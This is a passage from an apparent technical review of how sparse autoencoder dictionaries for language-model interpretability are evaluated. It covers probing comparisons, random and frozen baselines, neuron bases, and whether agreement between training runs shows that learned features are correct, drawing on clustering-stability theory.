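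Other rankings depended on the task. ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction but the best at single-feature probing when L0 was above 200. A low L0 often made features easier to interpret, but results on the Paris test were better with an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise but decline to combine the tests into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

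These comparisons rank SAEs against each other, so they don't show that any of them is worth using. Every SAE beat probes that used the same number of raw coordinates of the activation vector, but that is a weak baseline. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do better than SAEs on several of the tasks.

### SAEs against simpler methods

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made stronger comparisons on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included spotting front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence logically follows from another. They trained five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, on activations from Gemma-2-9B. The SAE classifiers used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two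 classes.

For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the five standard methods and once with the SAE classifiers added. An SAE classifier did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing it in those cases slightly lowered the average test score.

With plenty of balanced data, this isn't surprising, because SAE features are computed from the same activations and can't contain more information. But SAE classifiers also gave no meaningful average improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues used as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, or training labels of which up to half were wrong. SAEs might have been expected to help when data were scarce, since a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit.

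Classifiers built on learned features often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One classifier, trained to detect the phrase "living room", was tested on text in a different language from its training text. It used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024, so some of the features probably reflected patterns specific to the training set.

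A more recent comparison concerns changing a model instead of reading it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied AION-1, a model that estimates galaxy properties from images and other survey data. One of its inputs is a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Shifting this map by 25 pixels changed the estimated brightness of a typical galaxy by 79%, although the image stayed the same.

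Kendiukhov looked for a direction that would undo the damage when added to the model's internal activations. The simplest candidate was a difference of means, the average activation with the correct map minus the average with a shifted one. Kendiukhov built the SAE candidates from the features that responded most to a correct map. The 15 SAEs covered three widths and three values of k, with two extra seeds for each width at the middle k. All directions had the same length.

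| Source of the direction | Share of the damage undone |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 68.1% to 73.4% |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Random direction | 13.4% |

Every SAE beat the random direction, but only two of the 15 beat the difference of means. Three SAEs that differed only in seed undid 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the damage. That range of 18.4 percentage points is larger than the gap between the median SAE and the difference of means, so a researcher who trained one SAE could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the method. This is one task on one unusual model, but the same problem could affect any comparison that relies on a single seed.

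### Specifying the use

Even "useful for this concept" can be too vague a purpose. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that researchers usually find features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, and then use them to change the behaviour. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance measure ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

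Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would make an answer more or less likely. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, gave the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases across four pairs of models and SAEs. Linear probes fitted to the features' natural activity were right in only 17% to 35%, partly because they read only the last position in the text and so predict no change for a feature that is active only at earlier positions. A good score for detecting a concept is therefore weak evidence that the same features can control it.

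Judging a dictionary by its use also lets researchers choose the purpose after seeing the results. With eight tests and seven types of SAE, they can then find a purpose that favours almost any type. Hennig's demand that researchers be open about their aim helps only if they state that aim beforehand.

### Tests that need labels

Most of these tests require someone to name the concept in advance. Karvonen and colleagues note that their labelled tests cover only a small fraction of each SAE's features. Yet researchers often want a dictionary because it might reveal concepts that nobody has thought to label. Where labels exist, logistic regression or a difference of means can use them directly, so the tests compare SAEs with the strongest competing methods where SAEs are least needed. SAEs that do worse in these comparisons could still succeed at discovery, but the results don't show that they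 do.

Clustering has the same problem. Researchers often test algorithms on datasets with known classes, such as Fisher's measurements of 150 irises from three species, and measure how well the clusters match the classes. Hennig calls this an artificial situation. Success on the irises is informative only if the known classes resemble the unknown clusters the analyst wants to find, and researchers rarely discuss whether they do.

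Known classes may not form clusters. Men and women, for example, may give much the same answers to an attitude survey. Comparing clusters with known classes also gives an algorithm no credit for finding a different valid grouping. An SAE could score poorly for the same reason. If it has separate features for professors of law and professors of physics, neither will detect professors in general very well, although both may accurately describe what the model represents.

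Kantamneni and colleagues came closer to testing discovery when they used descriptions of SAE features to look for faults in their datasets, such as wrong labels and misleading patterns. They found some, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

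## The view that a score counts only against a random baseline

Most tests of usefulness require labels, which most features lack. Reconstruction error, interpretability scores and agreement between runs can be computed for any dictionary, but it is hard to know what value is good. K-means divides any set of points into K groups, even uniform noise, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a dictionary for any set of vectors. On this view, a score is informative only when compared with the score the same procedure gets on data with no structure to find.

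### The gap statistic

Because the k-means error J falls as K grows in any data, many analysts look for an elbow in its curve, a habit that Tibshirani and Walther describe as statistical folklore. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the curve with the one that data without clusters would produce. With k-means, the procedure is:

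1. Cluster the data for each K from 1 upwards, and record log J.
2. Generate B reference datasets with as many points as the real one, spread evenly over the same range.
3. Cluster each reference dataset in the same way, and average its log J over the B datasets for each K.
4. Subtract the value for the real data from this average. The difference is Gap(K).
5. Choose the smallest K for which Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s, where s is the standard deviation of the reference values at K + 1, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B).

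For example, suppose 50 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another 50 between 9 and 10. The reference points are spread between 0 and 10. Ignoring random variation, the results are:

| K | J for the data | J for the reference | Gap(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,033 | 833 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 208 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 93 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 52 | 3.22 |

Going from one cluster to two divides J by 244 in the data but only by 4 in the reference. The rule rejects K = 1, because the gap at K = 2 is much larger, and accepts K = 2. Using K = 4 splits each group in half and gives a gap as large as at K = 2, which is why the rule takes the smallest K that qualifies. If the data have no clusters, the gap stays near 0 and the rule usually returns K = 1, which the silhouette can't do.

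In simulations by Tibshirani and colleagues, the gap statistic usually did better than its competitors. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) shows that any K that satisfies the original rule also satisfies the rule without logarithms, but not the reverse. Removing the logarithm can therefore lower the number of clusters chosen, but never raise it.

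The choice of reference matters more. A good reference has every property of the data except the one being tested. Suppose the points are spread evenly along the diagonal of a square. Splitting them into two clusters divides J by 4, while splitting a reference that fills the square divides J by only 1.6. The gap therefore rises from 0 to 0.92, and the rule rejects K = 1 because the two coordinates are correlated, even though the points form no separate clusters. To avoid this, the software described in R Documentation's *clusGap* rotates the reference box by default to line up with the main directions of the data.

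### Testing whether there are any clusters

SigClust, a significance test from 2008, uses a different reference. Its null hypothesis is that all the points come from one normal distribution, which may be stretched in some directions. The analyst divides the data into two clusters and computes the cluster index, which is J for two clusters divided by J for one. The test then fits a single normal distribution to the data, simulates many datasets from it, and splits each into two clusters. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with an index at least as low as that of the real data.

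The simulation is necessary because the index is low even without clusters. If a large sample comes from one normal distribution along a line, cutting it at the mean gives an index of 0.36, so the split removes 64% of the squared error. Points spread evenly along the line give 0.25. With enough such points, SigClust would reject its null hypothesis, even though the gap statistic uses this same pattern to represent data without clusters. A significant result shows that the data don't fit one normal distribution, but they may still not contain two groups.

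### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Gao, Bien and Witten showed that clustering data and then running an ordinary t-test for a difference between the clusters gives false positives. Suppose 100 points come from a single standard normal distribution, and k-means splits them near the mean. The two halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8, and a standard deviation of about 0.6 within each half, which gives a t-value of about 13. That would be overwhelming evidence for two groups if the groups had been fixed in advance, but k-means chose them to be far apart.

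Clustering half the data and testing on the other half doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst still has to assign the new points to clusters, and choosing the nearest centre for each one sorts them by value again. Gao, Bien and Witten instead calculate how often a difference this large would arise among datasets that lead the algorithm to the same clusters. Their calculation assumes normally distributed data.

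The same mistake is possible with feature dictionaries. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly differ from other inputs along the feature's encoder direction, but this would also be true for a random direction. Automated interpretability scores avoid some of this circularity because a description has to predict activity on text that the describing model hasn't seen. They still need a baseline, because descriptions of random directions may also predict well.

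In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field's situation with a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state alternative explanations and test their findings against them.

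### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting what an SAE can learn:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to activate each one.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
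- In the soft-frozen decoder, each feature direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

These dictionaries have 73,728 features each and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing uses only the single best feature, and causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan.

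| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder baseline scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so current measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They say this is a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs. They also report that most SAE types failed to recover known features in synthetic data, even though they reconstructed the data fairly well.

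"Match" is a generous description, because the headline comparison takes the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder does worse than the trained SAEs on probing, and the frozen decoder does much worse on reconstruction and editing. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per comparison, the other 19 results don't show that the methods are equally good.

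### How random the frozen baselines are

These baselines are weaker nulls than noise because their unfrozen parts still learn from real activations. This is clearest with the frozen decoder, where the encoder learns without restriction. Probing and automated interpretability depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Good scores therefore suggest that an SAE can do well on these tests without a learned decoder, but they don't show that it has learned nothing. The frozen directions also carry some information about the data. In the version shown in the table, they come from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, and directions drawn without that information explained only 43% of the variance.

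Directions in the soft-frozen decoder can still move substantially. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a ground-truth feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within any of the permitted regions. This rules out a close match, but a partial match is still possible.

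A tighter limit strengthens the case for a random baseline. If each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that start. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. Much of the performance on these two tests evidently doesn't depend on learning new decoder directions.

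The frozen encoder is the strictest of the three baselines for tests of when features are active, since only the thresholds can adapt. About 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing score was 0.64, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with the concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. This is the same multiple-testing problem as in the salmon study, and a baseline of the same width accounts for it.

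Baselines can also show that a test leaves little room for any method to succeed. The editing score averages two parts, whether the target fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect fails the first and passes the second, which gives about 0.5. In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. We can learn almost nothing about the features from a near tie there. The comparison is more informative in layer 12 of the Gemma model, where the trained SAE reached 0.72.

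Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with entirely random, untrained ones on CLIP, an image model, by looking at pictures that activated each feature. Some trained features in two layers represented clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Visual inspection can't measure the size of the difference.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

The gap statistic keeps the clustering algorithm the same and replaces the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did something closer to this by training ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they randomized every weight but kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they randomized everything except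 the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. A third version used the models' weights from before training.

They also made a noise control by feeding the trained model a new random vector at every position in place of the token's embedding. The same word then had a different vector each time it appeared, so the activations contained no consistent information about the text.

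The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance followed a similar pattern and was often far lower for the noise control than for the rest. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for smaller models, and earlier researchers had found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

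A random transformer still processes real text, so an SAE trained on its activations can find features of the text that the network has merely passed on. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and the columns of D are its directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse code with new directions. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

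Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models in what the features were about. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only a few tokens and high if its activity is spread over many. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. The random models thus gave simple features for particular tokens, which score well because they are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average interpretability score can fail to show what more SAEs learn from trained models, not that they learn nothing more.

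The right random baseline depends on the claim. The noise control is enough to test whether a dictionary describes any consistent structure in the text, but a claim about what the language model has learned must be tested against the random transformer. The results also depend on how researchers randomise the transformer. Its original starting weights gave results less like the trained model's than redrawn weights did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights.

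Some measures distinguish trained from random networks better than others. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features recurred across seeds on a random GPT-2. Earlier work on a chess model found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained network than from a random one.

### Random dictionaries as a baseline for matching

Agreement between runs also needs a random baseline, because a search for the best match finds some similarity by chance. In two random dictionaries of the size Song and colleagues used (16,384 directions in 768 dimensions), a direction's closest counterpart in the other dictionary has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 on average, although a typical pair is much closer to perpendicular. The PW-MCC of 0.80 they reported is far above this. The chance level rises with dictionary width and falls with the number of dimensions, so raw scores from different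 models aren't directly comparable.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports every stability score alongside the score random dictionaries get on the same measure. In some short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training increased decoder agreement, but agreement in the features' activity and effects lagged behind.

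Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of one training run, explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final 0.86, while most feature directions were still close to their random starting points. At that stage, two runs with different seeds would have few directions in common, even though both would reconstruct well. A researcher who stopped training when the error levelled off could end up with directions that mostly reflect the seed.

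### The network's own neurons

A dictionary that beats a random baseline may still be no better than the network's own neurons. Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons that takes the activation vector as input. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activations. The neurons therefore form a dictionary of the block's output, with a direction (the fixed vector) and a coefficient (the number) for each neuron. This dictionary doesn't have to be fitted, and it doesn't vary with the seed of an SAE.

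Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed unsuitable as units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to neurons gradually extending what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters.

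Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what the auditor treats as one thing. If a score counts only against a random baseline, interpreting the percentages also requires knowing how many random directions, or neurons in an untrained network, would pass the same audit.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives more specific measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy contrast, and telling a neuron's inputs apart from closely related ones would be a harder test.

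Sparsity varies between models. In one model that uses only some of its neurons for each token, 320 of the 4,096 selected neurons per layer were enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of one prediction may therefore involve far more active units than the 50 to 150 features per input that Karvonen and colleagues suggest for SAEs.

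In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" to the output in both cases. The 1% figure can't be compared with the interpretability scores of SAE features, because those scores don't measure what a feature adds to the output.

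*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. An SAE therefore has to improve on neurons enough to justify training it, since neurons need no fitting. In *SAEBench*, every SAE beat the raw coordinates of the activation vector passed between layers, but it remains open whether SAEs also beat neurons.

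## Does agreement between runs show that features are correct?

A network's neurons are the same every time researchers examine them, but nobody takes this as evidence that neurons are the right units. Agreement between two SAEs seems more informative because each training run could have ended differently. How strongly it supports the features depends on why the runs agree, and statisticians have already studied this question for clusterings.

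### A wrong clustering can be stable

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál asked what a stability test measures when data are plentiful. Suppose two analysts draw separate samples from the same source, and each finds the clustering with the lowest error on their sample. The two clusterings disagree about a pair of points if only one of them puts both points in the same cluster. Ben-David and colleagues call the algorithm stable if the expected share of such pairs approaches zero as the samples grow.

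They proved that this happens whenever a single clustering has the lowest error on the whole distribution. With enough data, the error on a sample is close to the true error, so both analysts get clusterings close to that one and therefore close to each other. The proof doesn't depend on whether K is right.

In one of their examples, half of the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. K-means with K = 3 has to split one of these two groups. Splitting either one lowers the average squared distance to the cluster center from 1.33 to 0.83, so which one is split depends on random variation in the sample. Two samples lead to different splits half of the time, and the resulting clusterings then disagree on whether two points belong together for a quarter of all pairs, so K = 3 is unstable, as one would hope.

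Now suppose the first group has 45% of the points and the second has 55%. Splitting the second group gives an average squared distance of 0.78, and splitting the first gives 0.88. With enough data, k-means always splits the second group, so K = 3 is stable even though there are only two groups. By a rough calculation, k-means would split the first group instead in about a quarter of samples of 100 points, but almost never in samples of 10,000.

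The same can happen when K is too small. K-means with K = 2 is also stable on the three groups at 0, 3 and 100, for which the silhouette gave the wrong answer, because it always merges the first two groups. If the groups were at the corners of an equilateral triangle, there would be three equally good ways to merge two of them, and the clusterings of two samples would agree only a third of the time. K-means is also stable for every K on points spread evenly along a line, even though those points have no clusters.

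Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is not a suitable tool for choosing the number of clusters.

### Two replies

Shamir and Tishby replied that instability can fall to zero at different speeds for different values of K. As von Luxburg explains, they multiply the instability by the square root of the sample size and show that the result settles at a value that depends on K.

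With K = 3 in the 45:55 example, one boundary runs through the middle of the second group, at 14. It falls in slightly different places for two samples of 10,000 points, so about 0.24% of the points change sides. With samples of a million points, about 0.024% change sides. With K = 2, the boundary lies in the empty gap, so no points change sides. As the sample size n grows, the instability vanishes for both values of K, but when multiplied by √n it stays at about 0.24 for K = 3 and at 0 for K = 2.

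Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of the data in a narrow band around the boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be. This suggests that unstable clusterings tend to have boundaries in dense regions. The reverse does not always hold, because they also found stable clusterings that cut through dense regions, though von Luxburg considers such cases artificial. Ben-David and von Luxburg also showed that without strong assumptions about the distribution, nobody can guarantee how close the stability measured on a finite sample is to the true value.

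Actual k-means runs often stop at a local minimum. Von Luxburg distinguishes "jittering", where a boundary moves slightly from sample to sample, from "jumping", where the algorithm ends in a different solution. She thinks jumping usually matters more in practice.

When the data form two well-separated bell-shaped groups and the starting centres are chosen suitably, k-means with K = 2 almost always finds both groups. With K = 3, it splits the first group in about half of the runs and the second in the rest. k-means can therefore be unstable when K is too large, even on asymmetric data.

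When K is too small, runs of k-means may or may not agree. In one of von Luxburg's examples with three groups of equal size, k-means with K = 2 nearly always merges the same two groups. When one group has 60% of the points, it sometimes merges one pair and sometimes another.

Von Luxburg is cautiously optimistic about using stability to choose the number of clusters, but only when there are around ten, not a hundred. With many clusters, one badly placed boundary barely affects the overall stability score, and the starting centres are less likely to cover every group. An SAE with 16,000 features is far outside this range.

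### Stable between clusters, unstable within them

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of too few clusters by requiring that a good clustering be stable and also that none of its clusters have a stable partition. The paper's score, Stadion, is the stability of the whole clustering minus the average stability, weighted by cluster size, found when the algorithm divides each cluster again.

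K = 2 would score 1 for stability on the three groups at 0, 3 and 100. But the merged cluster, which holds two thirds of the points, also has a stable split, and this lowers the score. If single groups have no stable split, K = 2 scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, while K = 3 scores 1.

Mourer and colleagues add noise to the points instead of drawing subsamples, because subsampling a large dataset hardly moves the cluster boundaries. They keep the best of many k-means runs, which largely prevents jumping between solutions. Strong noise merges nearby groups, so they calculate the score over a range of noise levels and combine the results.

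The additional requirement is hard to apply to feature dictionaries. The inputs that activate a "mammal" feature include separate groups about pigs, dogs and whales, which a second SAE would probably find every time. The feature would therefore fail the requirement, even though a dictionary can reasonably contain both "mammal" and "pig". Stable parts within a cluster suggest that K is too small in a partition, but in a dictionary they may only mean that the feature is general.

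### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Ben-David and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on k-means, and they also apply it to other clustering methods. The same reasoning suggests that different SAE runs will agree if one dictionary is clearly the best for the SAE's objective and training reliably finds it. The remaining questions are when there is only one best dictionary and whether it is the true one.

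Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which Song and colleagues adapted, guarantees uniqueness for sufficiently varied data, but only after the analyst has fixed the number of features and how many can be active at once.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow both of these numbers to vary. They assume that a language model builds its activations exactly from M true features, with at most K active at once. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with freely varying strengths, and that different sparse codes give clearly different activation vectors.

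They then prove that, to describe all the activations exactly, a competing dictionary of this well-behaved kind must sometimes use at least K features at once, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M features in total.

The combination dictionary can describe every item with one active feature instead of two because the coloured shapes don't vary in strength. It couldn't describe a faintly red, strongly square item, such as e1 + 3e3, because each combination contains as much colour as shape.

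Peng and colleagues also prove a result for dictionaries too narrow to hold every true feature. If such a dictionary's error is close to the lowest possible, it should approximately recover the most common true features. This requires the right limit on active features, and data in which, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. The main theorem therefore excludes hierarchies like "pig" and "mammal", but they prove an adjusted version for these.

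They tested the resulting predictions on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five wider SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was usually 0% and at most 15%.

These results fit the theory, but a bias shared by all the SAEs could also produce matches. Such a bias less easily explains matches across datasets, because if an SAE mixes features that often occur together, the mixtures should change when the data change. However, some patterns are common to nearly all text, so shared mixtures remain possible.

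### How every run can find the same wrong dictionary

On the coloured shapes, an SAE of width four with no constant offset and one active feature at a time can reach zero error only by learning the combination dictionary. All runs that reach zero error therefore agree perfectly, even if the data was generated by sampling colour and shape separately, in which case each learned direction is a blend of two true ones.

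For SAEs with a low L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error. A small change towards mixed features always lowers the error, so training moves away from the correct solution whatever the starting weights are. Training with more seeds doesn't remove this bias, because every run minimises the same objective.

An algorithm can also be stable because its output doesn't depend on the data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that any algorithm that always returns the same clustering is perfectly stable. Similarly, dictionaries would agree perfectly across runs if every run used the same random directions, fixed in advance. The frozen-decoder results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest that such dictionaries could still explain more than half of the variance.

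### Agreement and recovery on synthetic data

These cases show that agreement can be misleading, but not how often. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with the recovery of known features in its tests of a new method, ConSDL.

Instead of using an encoder, ConSDL takes each activation vector a and searches for the nonnegative coefficients f that minimise

½‖a − W_dec f − b_dec‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

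The method then recalculates the size of the nonzero coefficients without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the directions. A further penalty pushes apart directions that are very similar and active on the same input. The idea is that poor coefficients lead to poor updates of the directions, which may be one reason runs diverge.

The synthetic data had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features. Choi and colleagues tested 16 settings, combining four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 true features, with four degrees of imbalance between common and rare features. They trained ConSDL and six types of SAE with three seeds in each setting. ConSDL's directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the true ones in every setting, while the other methods did much worse on large or unbalanced dictionaries.

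Across all methods and settings, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. Choi and colleagues say agreement doesn't prove recovery but consider it a useful additional measure when the true features are unknown.

Pooling the results could exaggerate the correlation. Most methods do well in easy settings and badly in hard ones, so agreement and recovery would rise and fall together even if agreement couldn't tell a good method from a bad one on the same data. A researcher with one language model needs the comparison within a single setting. Here are the results for 6,144 features with fairly strong imbalance:

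| Method | Directions: agreement | Directions: recovery | Coefficients: agreement | Coefficients: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MP-SAE | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| TopK | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| ReLU | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Matryoshka | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| iSAE | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

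Apart from MP-SAE, the methods with better agreement generally recovered more of the true directions, as they did in most of the other settings. The correlation is therefore not just a result of pooling.

MP-SAE chooses its active features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones missed. In nine of the 16 settings, the agreement between runs was 0.50 to 0.64, but the similarity of its directions to the true ones was only 0.18 to 0.25, not far above the chance level of about 0.15. It would rank second in this table by agreement and last by recovery of the true directions.

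A likely explanation is that nearly all of its directions share a component. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.77 with the same vector and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.6, even if they come from different runs. The counts of near-copies fit this explanation. Choi and colleagues average these counts over four similarity thresholds, from 0.6 to 0.9. In the two smaller sizes with strong imbalance, the average is about a quarter of the dictionary, as it would be if almost every direction had a near-copy at the 0.6 threshold but hardly any had one at 0.7.

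Agreement between coefficients was at most 0.12 in these nine settings, so it did reveal the problem. Two runs should therefore agree on when features are active as well as on their directions.

Choi and colleagues tested whether agreement reveals a failure to find the features, but not whether it reveals a bias that every run shares, which is the most worrying case. The true features in their data were active independently of each other, whereas the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe comes from correlated features. For the SAEs whose L0 can be set directly, Choi and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 and kept the best, so they never set one below the true average of 60.

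On real activations from two image models and two small language models, ConSDL's average agreement between runs was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for coefficients. MP-SAE came closest on directions, at 0.82, but its coefficients agreed at only 0.49. The best competing score for coefficients was 0.69. But ConSDL's features weren't clearly more useful. On 113 classification tasks with Pythia-160M, its best single feature per task scored 0.73 on average, level with the best SAEs. Its best five features scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs. At the largest width, ConSDL also took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

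### Raising agreement by constraint

Another way to make runs agree is to limit the dictionaries they can return. Archetypal SAEs, introduced by Fel and colleagues in 2025, restrict each direction to a weighted average of activation vectors. According to Choi and colleagues, the method first summarises the data by k-means centres and then builds the directions from those centres.

This keeps directions close to the data, but it may exclude the correct ones. On the coloured shapes, no direction for "red" alone is available. The closest substitute is the average of a red square and a red round, which has a cosine of 0.82 with "red". Subtracting the mean of the data first would solve the problem here, because the shapes would then cancel in that average and leave only colour. Choi and colleagues couldn't get archetypal SAEs to train stably in their settings, so they left them out of the comparison.

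Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On one layer of Pythia-70M, the share of live features that TopK SAEs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the setting with 40 active features. The number of shared features therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600.

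They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text, to push the text towards the feature's concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. However, they tested only features for which a language model had produced a valid description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%.

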